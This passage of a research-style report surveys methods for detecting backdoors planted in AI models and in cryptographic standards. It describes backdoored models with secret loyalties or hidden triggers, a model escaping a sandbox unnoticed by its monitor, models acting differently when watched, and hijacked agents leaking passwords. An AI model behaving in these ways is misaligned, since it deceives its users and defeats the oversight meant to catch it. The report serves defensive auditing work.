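| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many starting texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many prepared openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

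The best tools took the model out of its usual role. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Chatting with the model rarely exposed this, but when it had to write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This clue let the auditing agent identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another.

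Auditors' success depended as much on how the models had learned their behaviour as on the tools. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. No tool beat plain chat on the hardest group by more than 2.1 percentage points. Many of the 14 behaviours appear in everyday conversation, so these rates probably overstate an auditor's chances of finding a backdoor with a rare trigger.

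### Audits for secret loyalties

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested a case closer to what a state might want. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them if doing so would benefit the politician, and otherwise behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations not meant to activate it.

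They then questioned the models in five ways and gave the auditor more information at each stage. Auditors who did not know the politician's name never exposed the loyalty, even when they knew which views activated it. Those who knew the name exposed it in 0% to 17% of responses, depending on the technique and the model's size.

An automated auditing agent could not reliably tell the loyal models from untouched ones either. Given both the politician and the activating views, it drew out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits. But the smallest untouched model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits under the same conditions, so an auditor without an untouched copy for comparison could easily have mistaken an untouched model for a loyal one.

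An auditor could in principle test every plausible beneficiary under every plausible condition. With 100 beneficiaries and 100 conditions, there would be 10,000 combinations. At 20 conversations per combination, the number Lamerton and Roger used, the audit would take 200,000 conversations, and someone would have to judge them all.

The study used small samples of 30 responses for each combination of technique, model and stage. The loyalty was unreliable outside the conversations it was built for, which would make it less useful to a saboteur. Lamerton and Roger think an attacker with more resources could make it more reliable.

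### Reconstructing triggers from the weights

An auditor who has the model's weights can try to reconstruct the trigger from them. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that does this without prior information about the trigger or the behavior it sets off. The scanner takes the model's files and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

The scanner relies on three tendencies of backdoored models. They memorise some of the examples used to plant the backdoor, and the scanner can get them to repeat fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. When a trigger appears in a prompt, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the text, and its answer becomes unusually predictable. Many backdoors also respond to incomplete versions of their trigger, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

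Microsoft tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

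The scanner works best on triggers that always produce the same response. In a harder test on six models whose trigger made them write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. This limitation matters because a deniable backdoor in a coding agent would probably add a different bug each time. The scanner also cannot examine a model that outsiders can reach only through its developer's service. Microsoft recommends using it alongside other defences.

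Searching a model for memorised training examples may also miss a backdoor if the model memorised little of the data used to plant it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this search on their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues built a much larger test in *ToxScreen* (2026), with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison. They tried three automated methods of searching for prompts that set off a given behaviour. The methods never recovered a planted trigger and found ordinary jailbreaks instead.

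A simpler test did better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 words and word fragments to about 150 prompts and counted how often each one set off the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases. But they had put the real trigger on the list themselves, so the test showed only that an auditor could recognise a short trigger after trying it. Longer triggers also take far more work to find, because testing every possible pair of words or fragments would need about 86 billion runs, compared with 3.6 million for single ones.

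In some models, almost anything set off the unwanted behaviour, including 97% of random candidates in one model, so the real trigger didn't stand out. Hughes and colleagues could discard most false candidates by measuring how each one affected the parts of the model responsible for refusing requests. They also consider it a warning sign in itself if a model is unusually easy to jailbreak, although careless training could have the same effect.

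A trigger based on an idea can be easier to find by accident than one based on a fixed phrase. One model learned to misbehave when a prompt contained any of several phrases for Joe Biden, and it also did so for Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Hughes and colleagues warn that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's circumstances rather than on particular words, but they did not test such triggers.

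### The results of TrojAI

TrojAI was IARPA's programme on finding backdoors. Several teams built detectors, and testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Over the years, the tests covered image recognition, language, game-playing and cybersecurity models. The programme ended with a report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 23 January 2026).

The teams settled on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models if the auditor has clean and backdoored examples to learn from, but it gets much worse as models grow. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would activate a backdoor. It takes much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions.

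A late TrojAI experiment showed that detectors' scores depended heavily on the backdoors in the test. TrojAI scored detectors by the chance that they would rate a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 competition on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, the four best teams all scored 1. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. The scores varied widely, and the worst fell to about 0.5.

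In an earlier competition on question-answering models, unreliable triggers lowered the typical score by less than 0.05, so the effect is not universal. Where it occurs, it helps a saboteur who wants deniability, because a backdoor that works only some of the time also looks more like an ordinary fault.

Clean models caused false alarms because they can develop something like a trigger by accident. An image model that has seen cows mostly in fields may treat grass as a sign of a cow. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural trojans" and note that attackers could exploit them like planted ones. Statistical tests helped to separate the two kinds, but doing so reliably is still an open research problem.

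Many detectors were also tuned too closely to the models in one competition. Changing a model's training settings, such as its learning rate, could make a detector much less accurate. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team. Even when a detector found a backdoor, nobody could be sure of removing it completely without damaging the model.

Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are "a security crisis" and have made the older detection methods obsolete. That seems too pessimistic about short, fixed triggers, given the later results of Microsoft's scanner. But TrojAI did not test its detectors on AI agents, advanced reasoning models or the largest language models, which are the systems that governments now use most.

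### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's activations can reveal hidden behaviour that its answers do not. The simplest tool for examining them is a probe, a small classifier trained to distinguish two kinds of activation, such as those from honest and deceptive answers.

"Sleeper Agents", a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, showed that backdoors could survive safety training and that training a model on hostile prompts could teach it to hide its trigger better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Hubinger's co-author Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues later used probes to detect when such models were about to misbehave, and that the probes scored above 0.99 on the measure TrojAI used.

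This kind of probe reacts only when the trigger is present, so it works better for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting it beforehand. It may also fail on other families of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade a known probe.

Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations down into separate features, which people can often interpret. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied them to models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers already knew the trigger, which an auditor usually wouldn't. TrojAI's testers found it difficult to isolate a backdoor this way without labelled examples.

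Tools that inspect a model's internals can still provide clues. In AuditBench, an agent using only chat discovered one model's scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 investigations. With sparse autoencoders, it succeeded in 8 of 16, because they revealed features related to regulation and criticism of government, which the agent then asked the model about. With a good prompting tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so better auditors might get more out of the same tools.

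### Comparing a model with another version

A backdoored model should differ from a clean one on prompts related to the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues used this to build a test that does not need a clean copy of the same model. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts do not contain the trigger, the public model learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then give the trained model and the suspect model new prompts and rank the prompts by how much the activations differ.

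One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. The method ranked prompts about Harry Potter well above most others, so an auditor reading the top of the list would have had a good clue. The ranking scored 0.78, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random order averages 0.18. The method did less well on a model that responded to one exact marker, scoring 0.40 against 0.17 for a random order.

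The method only helps if the auditor's prompts include something close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately added a few such prompts to their collection, though they argue that any large collection would contain them. They also tried to defeat their own method by training a backdoored model to resemble the public one, but this failed to hide the backdoor without weakening it.

Auditors can make a closer comparison if they have an earlier version of the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after extra training, and inferred the subject of that training significantly more accurately than methods that relied on prompting. Such a comparison would be particularly useful if a saboteur had altered a finished model. But most models in these experiments received narrow extra training, which tends to leave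 clear traces. The later training of a commercial model covers many subjects at once, so the traces of a backdoor would be harder to find.

If a model's original training data was poisoned, every version of the model may contain the backdoor. One of TrojAI's more successful methods works without a trusted version. The auditor trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then looks for statistical differences between the suspect and its students that do not appear between clean models and their students.

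### Inspecting the training data

The training data may contain the examples that planted a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger asked an AI model to rate 100 random conversations from their loyal models' training data from 1 to 5, with 5 being the most concerning. They repeated this for three mixtures of poisoned and ordinary conversations.

| Share of poisoned conversations | Expected number in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among those |
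|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The rater missed at least half of the poisoned conversations, but a developer needs to find only one to start an investigation. The rater also needed no information about the politician, whereas the questioning techniques failed without the name. For a developer that has the data, the rater looks like the best way to find this kind of secret loyalty.

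A real saboteur would probably poison far less of the training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 researchers, including some at Anthropic, found that about 250 malicious documents could implant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. If a billion training documents contained 250 poisoned ones, a random sample of a million would have only about a 22% chance of including any of them. An automated filter could check all billion documents, but if it wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, investigators would have to find the 250 among a million false alarms.

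Saboteurs may also be able to write poisoned examples that look harmless to both people and filters. An insider could delete the examples after training. Outside auditors often can't see the data at all, because many companies publish a model's weights but not its training data. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to record what data they used and where it came from, which would at least let investigators trace a suspicious behaviour to a possible source.

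### Agents and models that suspect a test

Most of these experiments examined models that only produce text. Auditors can also watch what an agent does. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) describes backdoored agents that passed standard benchmarks but that researchers could catch by monitoring their tool use and examining their weights.

Developers often use another AI model to monitor an agent by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, warned that oversight would get harder. *Loss of Oversight*, the report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that gave this warning, drew on 25 interviews with experts. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster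 than the team had expected.

凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the December findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without writing out any steps, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. If a model can do more of its work without writing it down, a monitor that reads its reasoning sees less.

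In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. None of these models had a planted backdoor, but a monitor that misses these escapes could also miss the actions of a backdoored agent.

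Tests of behaviour also assume that a model acts the same way in a test as in normal use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A model can suspect a test and still behave normally, so this figure alone does not show that the model was hiding anything. But according to 凤凰网, AISI also found that models sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

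A backdoor with a fixed trigger works the same way whether or not the model detects that it is being audited. Detecting an audit matters much more when the model has a broad secret loyalty, because the model can then behave well until the audit is over.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant some backdoors that no efficient test can detect. An efficient test here is one whose running time stays manageable as the model gets larger.

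How widely the theorem applies depends on the auditor's access. If the auditor can only send inputs and read the results, the theorem covers any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank's model for approving or refusing loans. If the auditor has the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple models, namely those trained with a method called random Fourier features and networks with a single layer of randomly chosen units between input and output.

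The theorem means that no scanner can certify every kind of model as clean. It does not settle whether anyone can hide a backdoor equally well in a large language model from an auditor who has its weights. Nor is it evidence against the practical scanners, which look for backdoors that people plant by simpler means.

Like Dual EC, these backdoors have a secret key, and nobody can feasibly use them without it. In the version that applies to any classifier, even someone who sees the backdoor in use cannot make it work on a new input. A saboteur could therefore have both tight control and near-perfect secrecy, which none of the historical cases offered, although anyone who found the key would have proof of sabotage.

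Defenders could try to prevent or disable a backdoor without detecting it. A customer could demand mathematical proof that the trainer followed an agreed procedure, including in its use of random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that this would be expensive, and that it suits customers who know exactly what procedure they want. It would be much less helpful to customers who rely on the trainer's expertise, as nearly all users of commercial AI models do.

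### How much a clean audit proves

A clean audit makes a backdoor less likely, by an amount that depends on how often the audit would have found one. Let *b* be the probability of a backdoor before the audit, and *d* the chance that the audit would detect it. If the audit never raises false alarms, the probability of a backdoor after a clean result is

b(1 − d) ÷ (1 − bd)

Suppose that one model in a hundred has a backdoor. The table uses detection rates from the examples above.

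| Audit | Detection rate | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| A million random prompts, one-in-a-billion trigger | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Average AuditBench tool on the hardest models | 22% | 0.78% |
| Microsoft's scanner on its test models | 88% | 0.12% |

The random prompts provide almost no reassurance, while the scanner cuts the risk to about an eighth. But researchers measured these detection rates on backdoors they had built themselves. An intelligence service could test its backdoor against every published scanner before using it, so the true detection rate might be close to zero. Clean results from several different methods are stronger evidence, unless the methods all miss the same backdoors.

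A good audit can make a crude backdoor unlikely and force a saboteur to put more work into a subtle one, but it cannot rule out a backdoor. The result applies only to the version of the model the auditor examined, which a company can replace on its own servers the next day. It also does not cover the ordinary software that connects an agent to email and files.

A search for backdoors would also miss an agent whose maker had trained it less thoroughly to resist prompt injections, because such an agent has no trigger or hidden objective. Standard attack tests would show that the agent was easy to hijack, but not whether its maker had intended this.

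## How to tell a planted weakness from an accident

A saboteur, a rushed engineer and an odd batch of training data can all produce the same weakness in a model. To explain how it got there, an auditor has to look at the circumstances as well as the flaw.

### Questions that bear on intent

Investigators can ask whether the designers knew of a safer choice and refused it. The emails about Dual EC are damaging because they show that the NSA ruled out a way of generating the point Q that others could check. The Debian developer, by contrast, asked in public whether his change was safe, and nobody told him it wasn't. Designers sometimes refuse a safer option for honest reasons, such as cost or speed, so investigators also need to know what reason they gave at the time and whether the evidence supports it.

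A flaw that only one party can exploit, or that harms only one party's opponents, is more suspicious than one that exposes everybody. Favouring one party is weak evidence on its own, because many accidents happen to benefit someone.

A flaw is also suspicious if comparable systems would rarely have it by chance. Beierle and his colleagues used this reasoning to conclude that someone had weakened the GEA-1 phone cipher on purpose. The comparison is harder for AI models, because nobody knows how often honest training produces a given flaw, and the result depends on which models count as comparable. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of several models on 100 questions about China-sensitive topics. The answers of DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, differed consistently from those of the comparison models, but the answers of a copy hosted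 by Amazon's cloud service did not. Neither version stood out on 100 questions about American politics. The researchers note that their comparison models were mostly Western and that Asian ones might have given a different result.

The best evidence is usually a record of who made a change, when, and what they said about it. Such records can also clear people, as the mailing-list discussion did for the Debian developer.

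### How much each piece of evidence adds

Suppose that 1% of serious flaws are sabotage. Nobody knows the true share, but the example shows how to reason from one. Out of 10,000 flaws, 100 would be planted and 9,900 would be accidents. Now suppose that investigators find a suspicious feature in half of the planted flaws and in 5% of the accidental ones, so that the feature is ten times likelier under sabotage. They would find it in 50 planted flaws and 495 accidental ones. The chance that a flaw with this feature is sabotage is therefore

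50 ÷ (50 + 495) = 9.2%

Evidence that sounds damning leaves an accident about ten times as likely as sabotage, because accidents were so much more common to begin with.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer more directly:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the weakness was planted than if it was an accident. Here the ratio is 10, so the odds of sabotage rise from 1:99 to 10:99. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises them to 100:99, slightly better than even.

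| Chance of sabotage beforehand | After one piece of evidence | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Prior beliefs matter a great deal. Someone who already thinks a particular agency often plants flaws can reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same evidence than a sceptic would.

The table also assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. If two laboratories run the same prompts on the same model, the second result mostly repeats the first. If the second result, given the first, is only twice as likely under sabotage as by accident, the chance of sabotage rises from 9% to 17% instead of to 50%.

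A suspicious trait is weak evidence of sabotage if it often arises by accident. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave models from seven AI companies forced choices between countries, before and after post-training, the later stage that turns a program that continues text into an assistant. After post-training, six of the seven had shifted towards their developer's own country or region, so it is ordinary for a model to favour its home country. Even if every sabotaged model did the same, the likelihood ratio would be only 7/6, which would raise a 1% suspicion of sabotage to about 1.2%.

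### The NIST curve seeds

For more than two decades, people suspected sabotage in the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, which now help secure much of the web. To make each curve, the designers ran a number called a seed through a hash function and used the output to set the curve's parameters. A hash function is practically impossible to reverse, so nobody could pick a weak curve first and then find a seed for it. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explaining them, and it could have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

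A more transparent method would not have removed the problem completely. The Brainpool curves, published in 2005, took their seeds from the digits of π and *e*. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) calculated that a dishonest designer could still have chosen among plausible rules of this kind to get a curve with a weakness that affects only one curve in a million.

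The usual explanation for the NIST seeds was innocent but impossible to check. Jerry Solinas of the NSA had supposedly hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and then forgotten the wording. Solinas died in 2023, and later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward for the original phrase.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the seeds had come from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, not from a phrase. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing his own version of the program. When he set its clock value to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, the 1,842nd candidate was the published seed for P-256, one of the most widely used curves. Each seed is 160 bits long, which is far too long for the match to be a coincidence.

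The finding matters because it limits how much choice the NSA had. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to steer the standard towards a hypothetical class of weak curves, but it needed 70 bits of freedom, or about 10^21 possible seeds. Valsorda assumed that the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it. That makes

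63 million seconds × 16 ≈ 1 billion seeds

or barely 30 bits. This rules out the Bernstein–Lange technique, and Valsorda considers it too little freedom to aim at any small class of weak curves. A billion tries would still be enough to hit a weakness that affected one curve in a million. But such a weakness would affect an enormous number of curves, and outside mathematicians would have had to miss it for more than 25 years.

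Bayes' rule can also lower suspicion. Suppose a doubter first puts the chance of sabotage at 10%, then learns that the random number generator was seeded from the clock. If they think an honest designer is 100 times more likely than a saboteur to do this, they should lower their estimate to about 0.1%.

The program produces roughly twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the designers skipped the others. Valsorda suggests that checking the candidates may have used up some of the generator's output, or that a bug may have rejected good seeds half the time, but neither explanation fits well. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) adds that one seed from a less-used family of curves and most of the curves' base points (the fixed points from which users' calculations start) are also unexplained. The discovery has no bearing on Dual EC, where the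 suspicion concerns the relation between two points, not a seed.

The case also shows that the NSA's silence is weak evidence either way. The agency didn't explain its changes to the DES cipher or its choice of the curve seeds and the Dual EC points. The DES changes turned out to strengthen the cipher and the seeds now look innocent, but Dual EC almost certainly had a backdoor. If the agency always keeps quiet, its silence is about as likely with an honest design as with a sabotaged one.

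### How easily DeepSeek's agents were hijacked

The suspicion about DeepSeek has not been resolved. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on leading American models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

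CAISI called these results "shortcomings" and did not accuse DeepSeek of deliberately weakening its models. The obvious innocent explanation is that DeepSeek trained its models less against such attacks. A factor of 12 can arise without sabotage. In OpenAI's own 2026 figures, attacks succeeded about 20 times as often on its free model as on its best one, assuming both faced the same tests. Hijacking rates also depend heavily on who is attacking. CAISI's predecessor found that its own new attacks on an American agent worked far more often than existing ones.

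The weakness doesn't clearly favour China, either. Anyone can write a prompt injection, and DeepSeek's models are popular with Chinese companies and officials, whom American spies would like to hack.

A later test makes a national policy of releasing easily hijacked agents less likely. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, a model from another Chinese company. Against attacks that an automated system developed for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other models with downloadable weights, but not as long as the closed American ones. The comparison somewhat favored the American models, because CAISI tested them with their developers' extra safeguards on and tested the Chinese models without any. The result shows that a Chinese developer can release a resistant agent, but not whether DeepSeek's weakness was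 accidental. CAISI had evaluated the newer DeepSeek V4 two months earlier, but published findings only on its capabilities and cost.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. Its parent department, Commerce, promotes American industry, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced the 2025 results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The government has since renamed the centre. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre looks for backdoors in "adversaries'" systems and works to ensure American dominance of international standards. Its brief doesn't mention looking for backdoors in American models. The centre has also published results favourable to Chinese companies. It found GLM-5.2 hard to hijack and DeepSeek V4 cheaper to run than a comparable American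 model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Insecure code and political trigger words

In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported something closer to a triggered backdoor. Its report, *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), describes giving 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 while varying one irrelevant detail, such as who the code was for. The model attempted each task five times with each of 121 variations, for a total of 30,250 prompts. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so filters on DeepSeek's own service could not have affected the results.

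With no trigger words, 19% of R1's answers contained vulnerable code. One Western model in the comparison had a rate of 16%, according to Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an almost 50% increase, though the figures work out at 43%. CrowdStrike also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. In one follow-up, R1 built a website for Uyghurs that left its administration page open to everyone. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

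The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each variation produced only 250 answers. If the 19% baseline also comes from 250 answers, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. With 120 variations to compare against the baseline, we would expect three or four such gaps even if the added words had no effect. CrowdStrike doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Uren suspected the company of picking out its most dramatic result, because CrowdStrike gave no rates for Taiwan, Hong Kong or other prompts about Tibet. The significant results involved several groups the Chinese government dislikes, and that pattern is more persuasive than the Tibet figure.

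Another AI model judged whether the code was secure, and it agreed with a human expert on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. Its errors shouldn't have created the gap unless the trigger words also influenced its judgments.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training for this may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad. R1 might then behave badly in general when those groups come up, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

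Other studies make that explanation plausible. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, as one would expect if both companies trained their models to follow the same law. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training another DeepSeek model on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful answers. The model seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave more bad answers when its instructions mentioned coding. Ordinary features of the training data had become a trigger that nobody had designed. This support is indirect, because in these experiments training on insecure code led to bad behaviour in general, whereas CrowdStrike's explanation requires political training to lead to insecure code.

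Earlier CrowdStrike figures, published by the *Washington Post* in September 2025, are also consistent with an accident. The baseline was about 23%, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, and the rate was 42.1% for a project by the Islamic State, according to Tom's Hardware. China would have no special reason to sabotage the Islamic State's software through a public model, and a model that had learned negative associations with certain groups and wrote worse code for them would produce this pattern too.

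Later tests have not settled the matter. *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, by gersonkroiz, reports a failure to reproduce CrowdStrike's result but warns that the method may have been at fault. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code* reports that code got worse when certain triggers connected with the US government were present. The consulting firm repeated key tests up to 15 times and used matching prompts about Russia as a control. Both CrowdStrike and Booz Allen sell security services, including to the US government, and could win business from such findings.

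Politicians and campaigners were quicker to assume intent. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, wrote that the report highlighted "growing combined threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage". Representative Darin LaHood, who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices, said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party would "use any tool at its disposal". CrowdStrike's evidence doesn't establish intent. If its result is twice as likely under deliberate sabotage as under clumsy political training, someone who had put the chance of sabotage at 1% should raise it to about 2%. A company writing software for Uyghurs should still avoid the model, because insecure code is dangerous whatever caused it.

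### XZ Utils and the missing history of a model

Software projects usually keep the records that are missing in DeepSeek's case. In 2003 an intruder slipped a change into a copy of the source code for the Linux operating system. Schneier and colleagues describe how the change would have let any program take full control of the machine. The crucial line had one equals sign where a programmer would normally put two, so it could have passed for a typing error. But the project's main records contained no matching change, which made an innocent explanation much harder to believe than the code alone did. Developers caught the change before it reached users.

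The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux, is an even clearer example. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and found the backdoor in its two latest versions. It would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines, but those versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux.

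The slow logins led to the backdoor's discovery, and the project's public history then showed that someone had planted it. That history lists the date, account name and description of each change. An account called Jia Tan began contributing in 2021. Other accounts, with little other history, pressed the project's overworked maintainer to hand over some control, and Jia Tan gained the power to publish new versions. In 2024 someone used the account to add the hidden code inside files described as test data. The packages sent to users also contained a script, needed to activate the backdoor, that was missing from the public source code.

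No honest mistake would explain all of this. The backdoor also favoured one party, since only the keyholder could use it. The records identify only the account, Jia Tan. Many experts suspect a state was behind it, but nobody has publicly shown who was.

A model's file contains only the final values of its weights, with no readable record of which training example changed a number, who supplied that example or why. An investigator with two versions of the model can see which numbers differ, but neither file contains an author's name or a description for each change.

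Comparing versions of a model can help narrow down when a behaviour appeared. Bladon and Bent could trace national bias to post-training because the seven companies had published versions of their models from before and after that stage. They could not tell from the weights whether anyone had intended the bias. The model from the French company Mistral favoured France only when the researchers wrote to it in French, which looks like a trigger but could easily come from the French examples in its training.

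The developer may have much better evidence, such as the training data, the instructions given to the people who rated answers, and a log of who approved each step. With DeepSeek's records, investigators could check whether anyone had deliberately paired Tibet or the Uyghurs with insecure code. Outsiders can't see such records unless the developer chooses to share them or is legally required to. An insider who planted a backdoor might also have altered the records first.

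## What rules and institutions would prevent deliberate weakening

Better records of how developers train their models would help against planted backdoors, but would do little when a government orders a weakness by law, keeps a flaw secret or leaves a known problem unfixed. Those cases need other remedies. Dual EC is a useful test for all these remedies, including better records, because its history is well documented and none of the safeguards of its time stopped it.

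### Records of how a model was trained

Banerjee and Aarne want AI developers to save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and to keep a cryptographically signed record of the data and settings behind each one. Altering the record later would invalidate the signature. More than one person would have to approve a model before release, and someone independent would confirm that the released version matched the approved checkpoint.

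Once training is over, a developer can easily confirm that a model's weights match the approved version. A hash function turns the weights into a short code that changes if even one weight changes, so the developer only has to compare the two versions' codes. If Juniper had regularly compared its source code with an independently held copy in this way, it could have noticed in 2012 that someone had replaced the point Q. The same check could show customers that a company had not swapped a hosted model after an audit, but only if an outsider or tamper-resistant hardware ran it.

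Training itself is harder to verify, because the weights change at every step. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes up two bytes. One copy is then 2 terabytes, and keeping a copy from each of 100,000 training steps would take

2 terabytes × 100,000 = 200 petabytes

A developer could instead keep every thousandth copy, which would take 200 terabytes of storage. An auditor would then choose some of the 100 stretches between copies, repeat the training for those stretches and check that the results matched. If someone had tampered with one stretch, repeating ten at random would have a 10% chance of exposing it and would take a tenth of the computation used in the original training.

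Auditors can check a training run by repeating it only if training gives the same result every time, and at present it doesn't. Thousands of chips add numbers in an order that varies between runs, and because they round as they go, the order slightly changes the total. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play.

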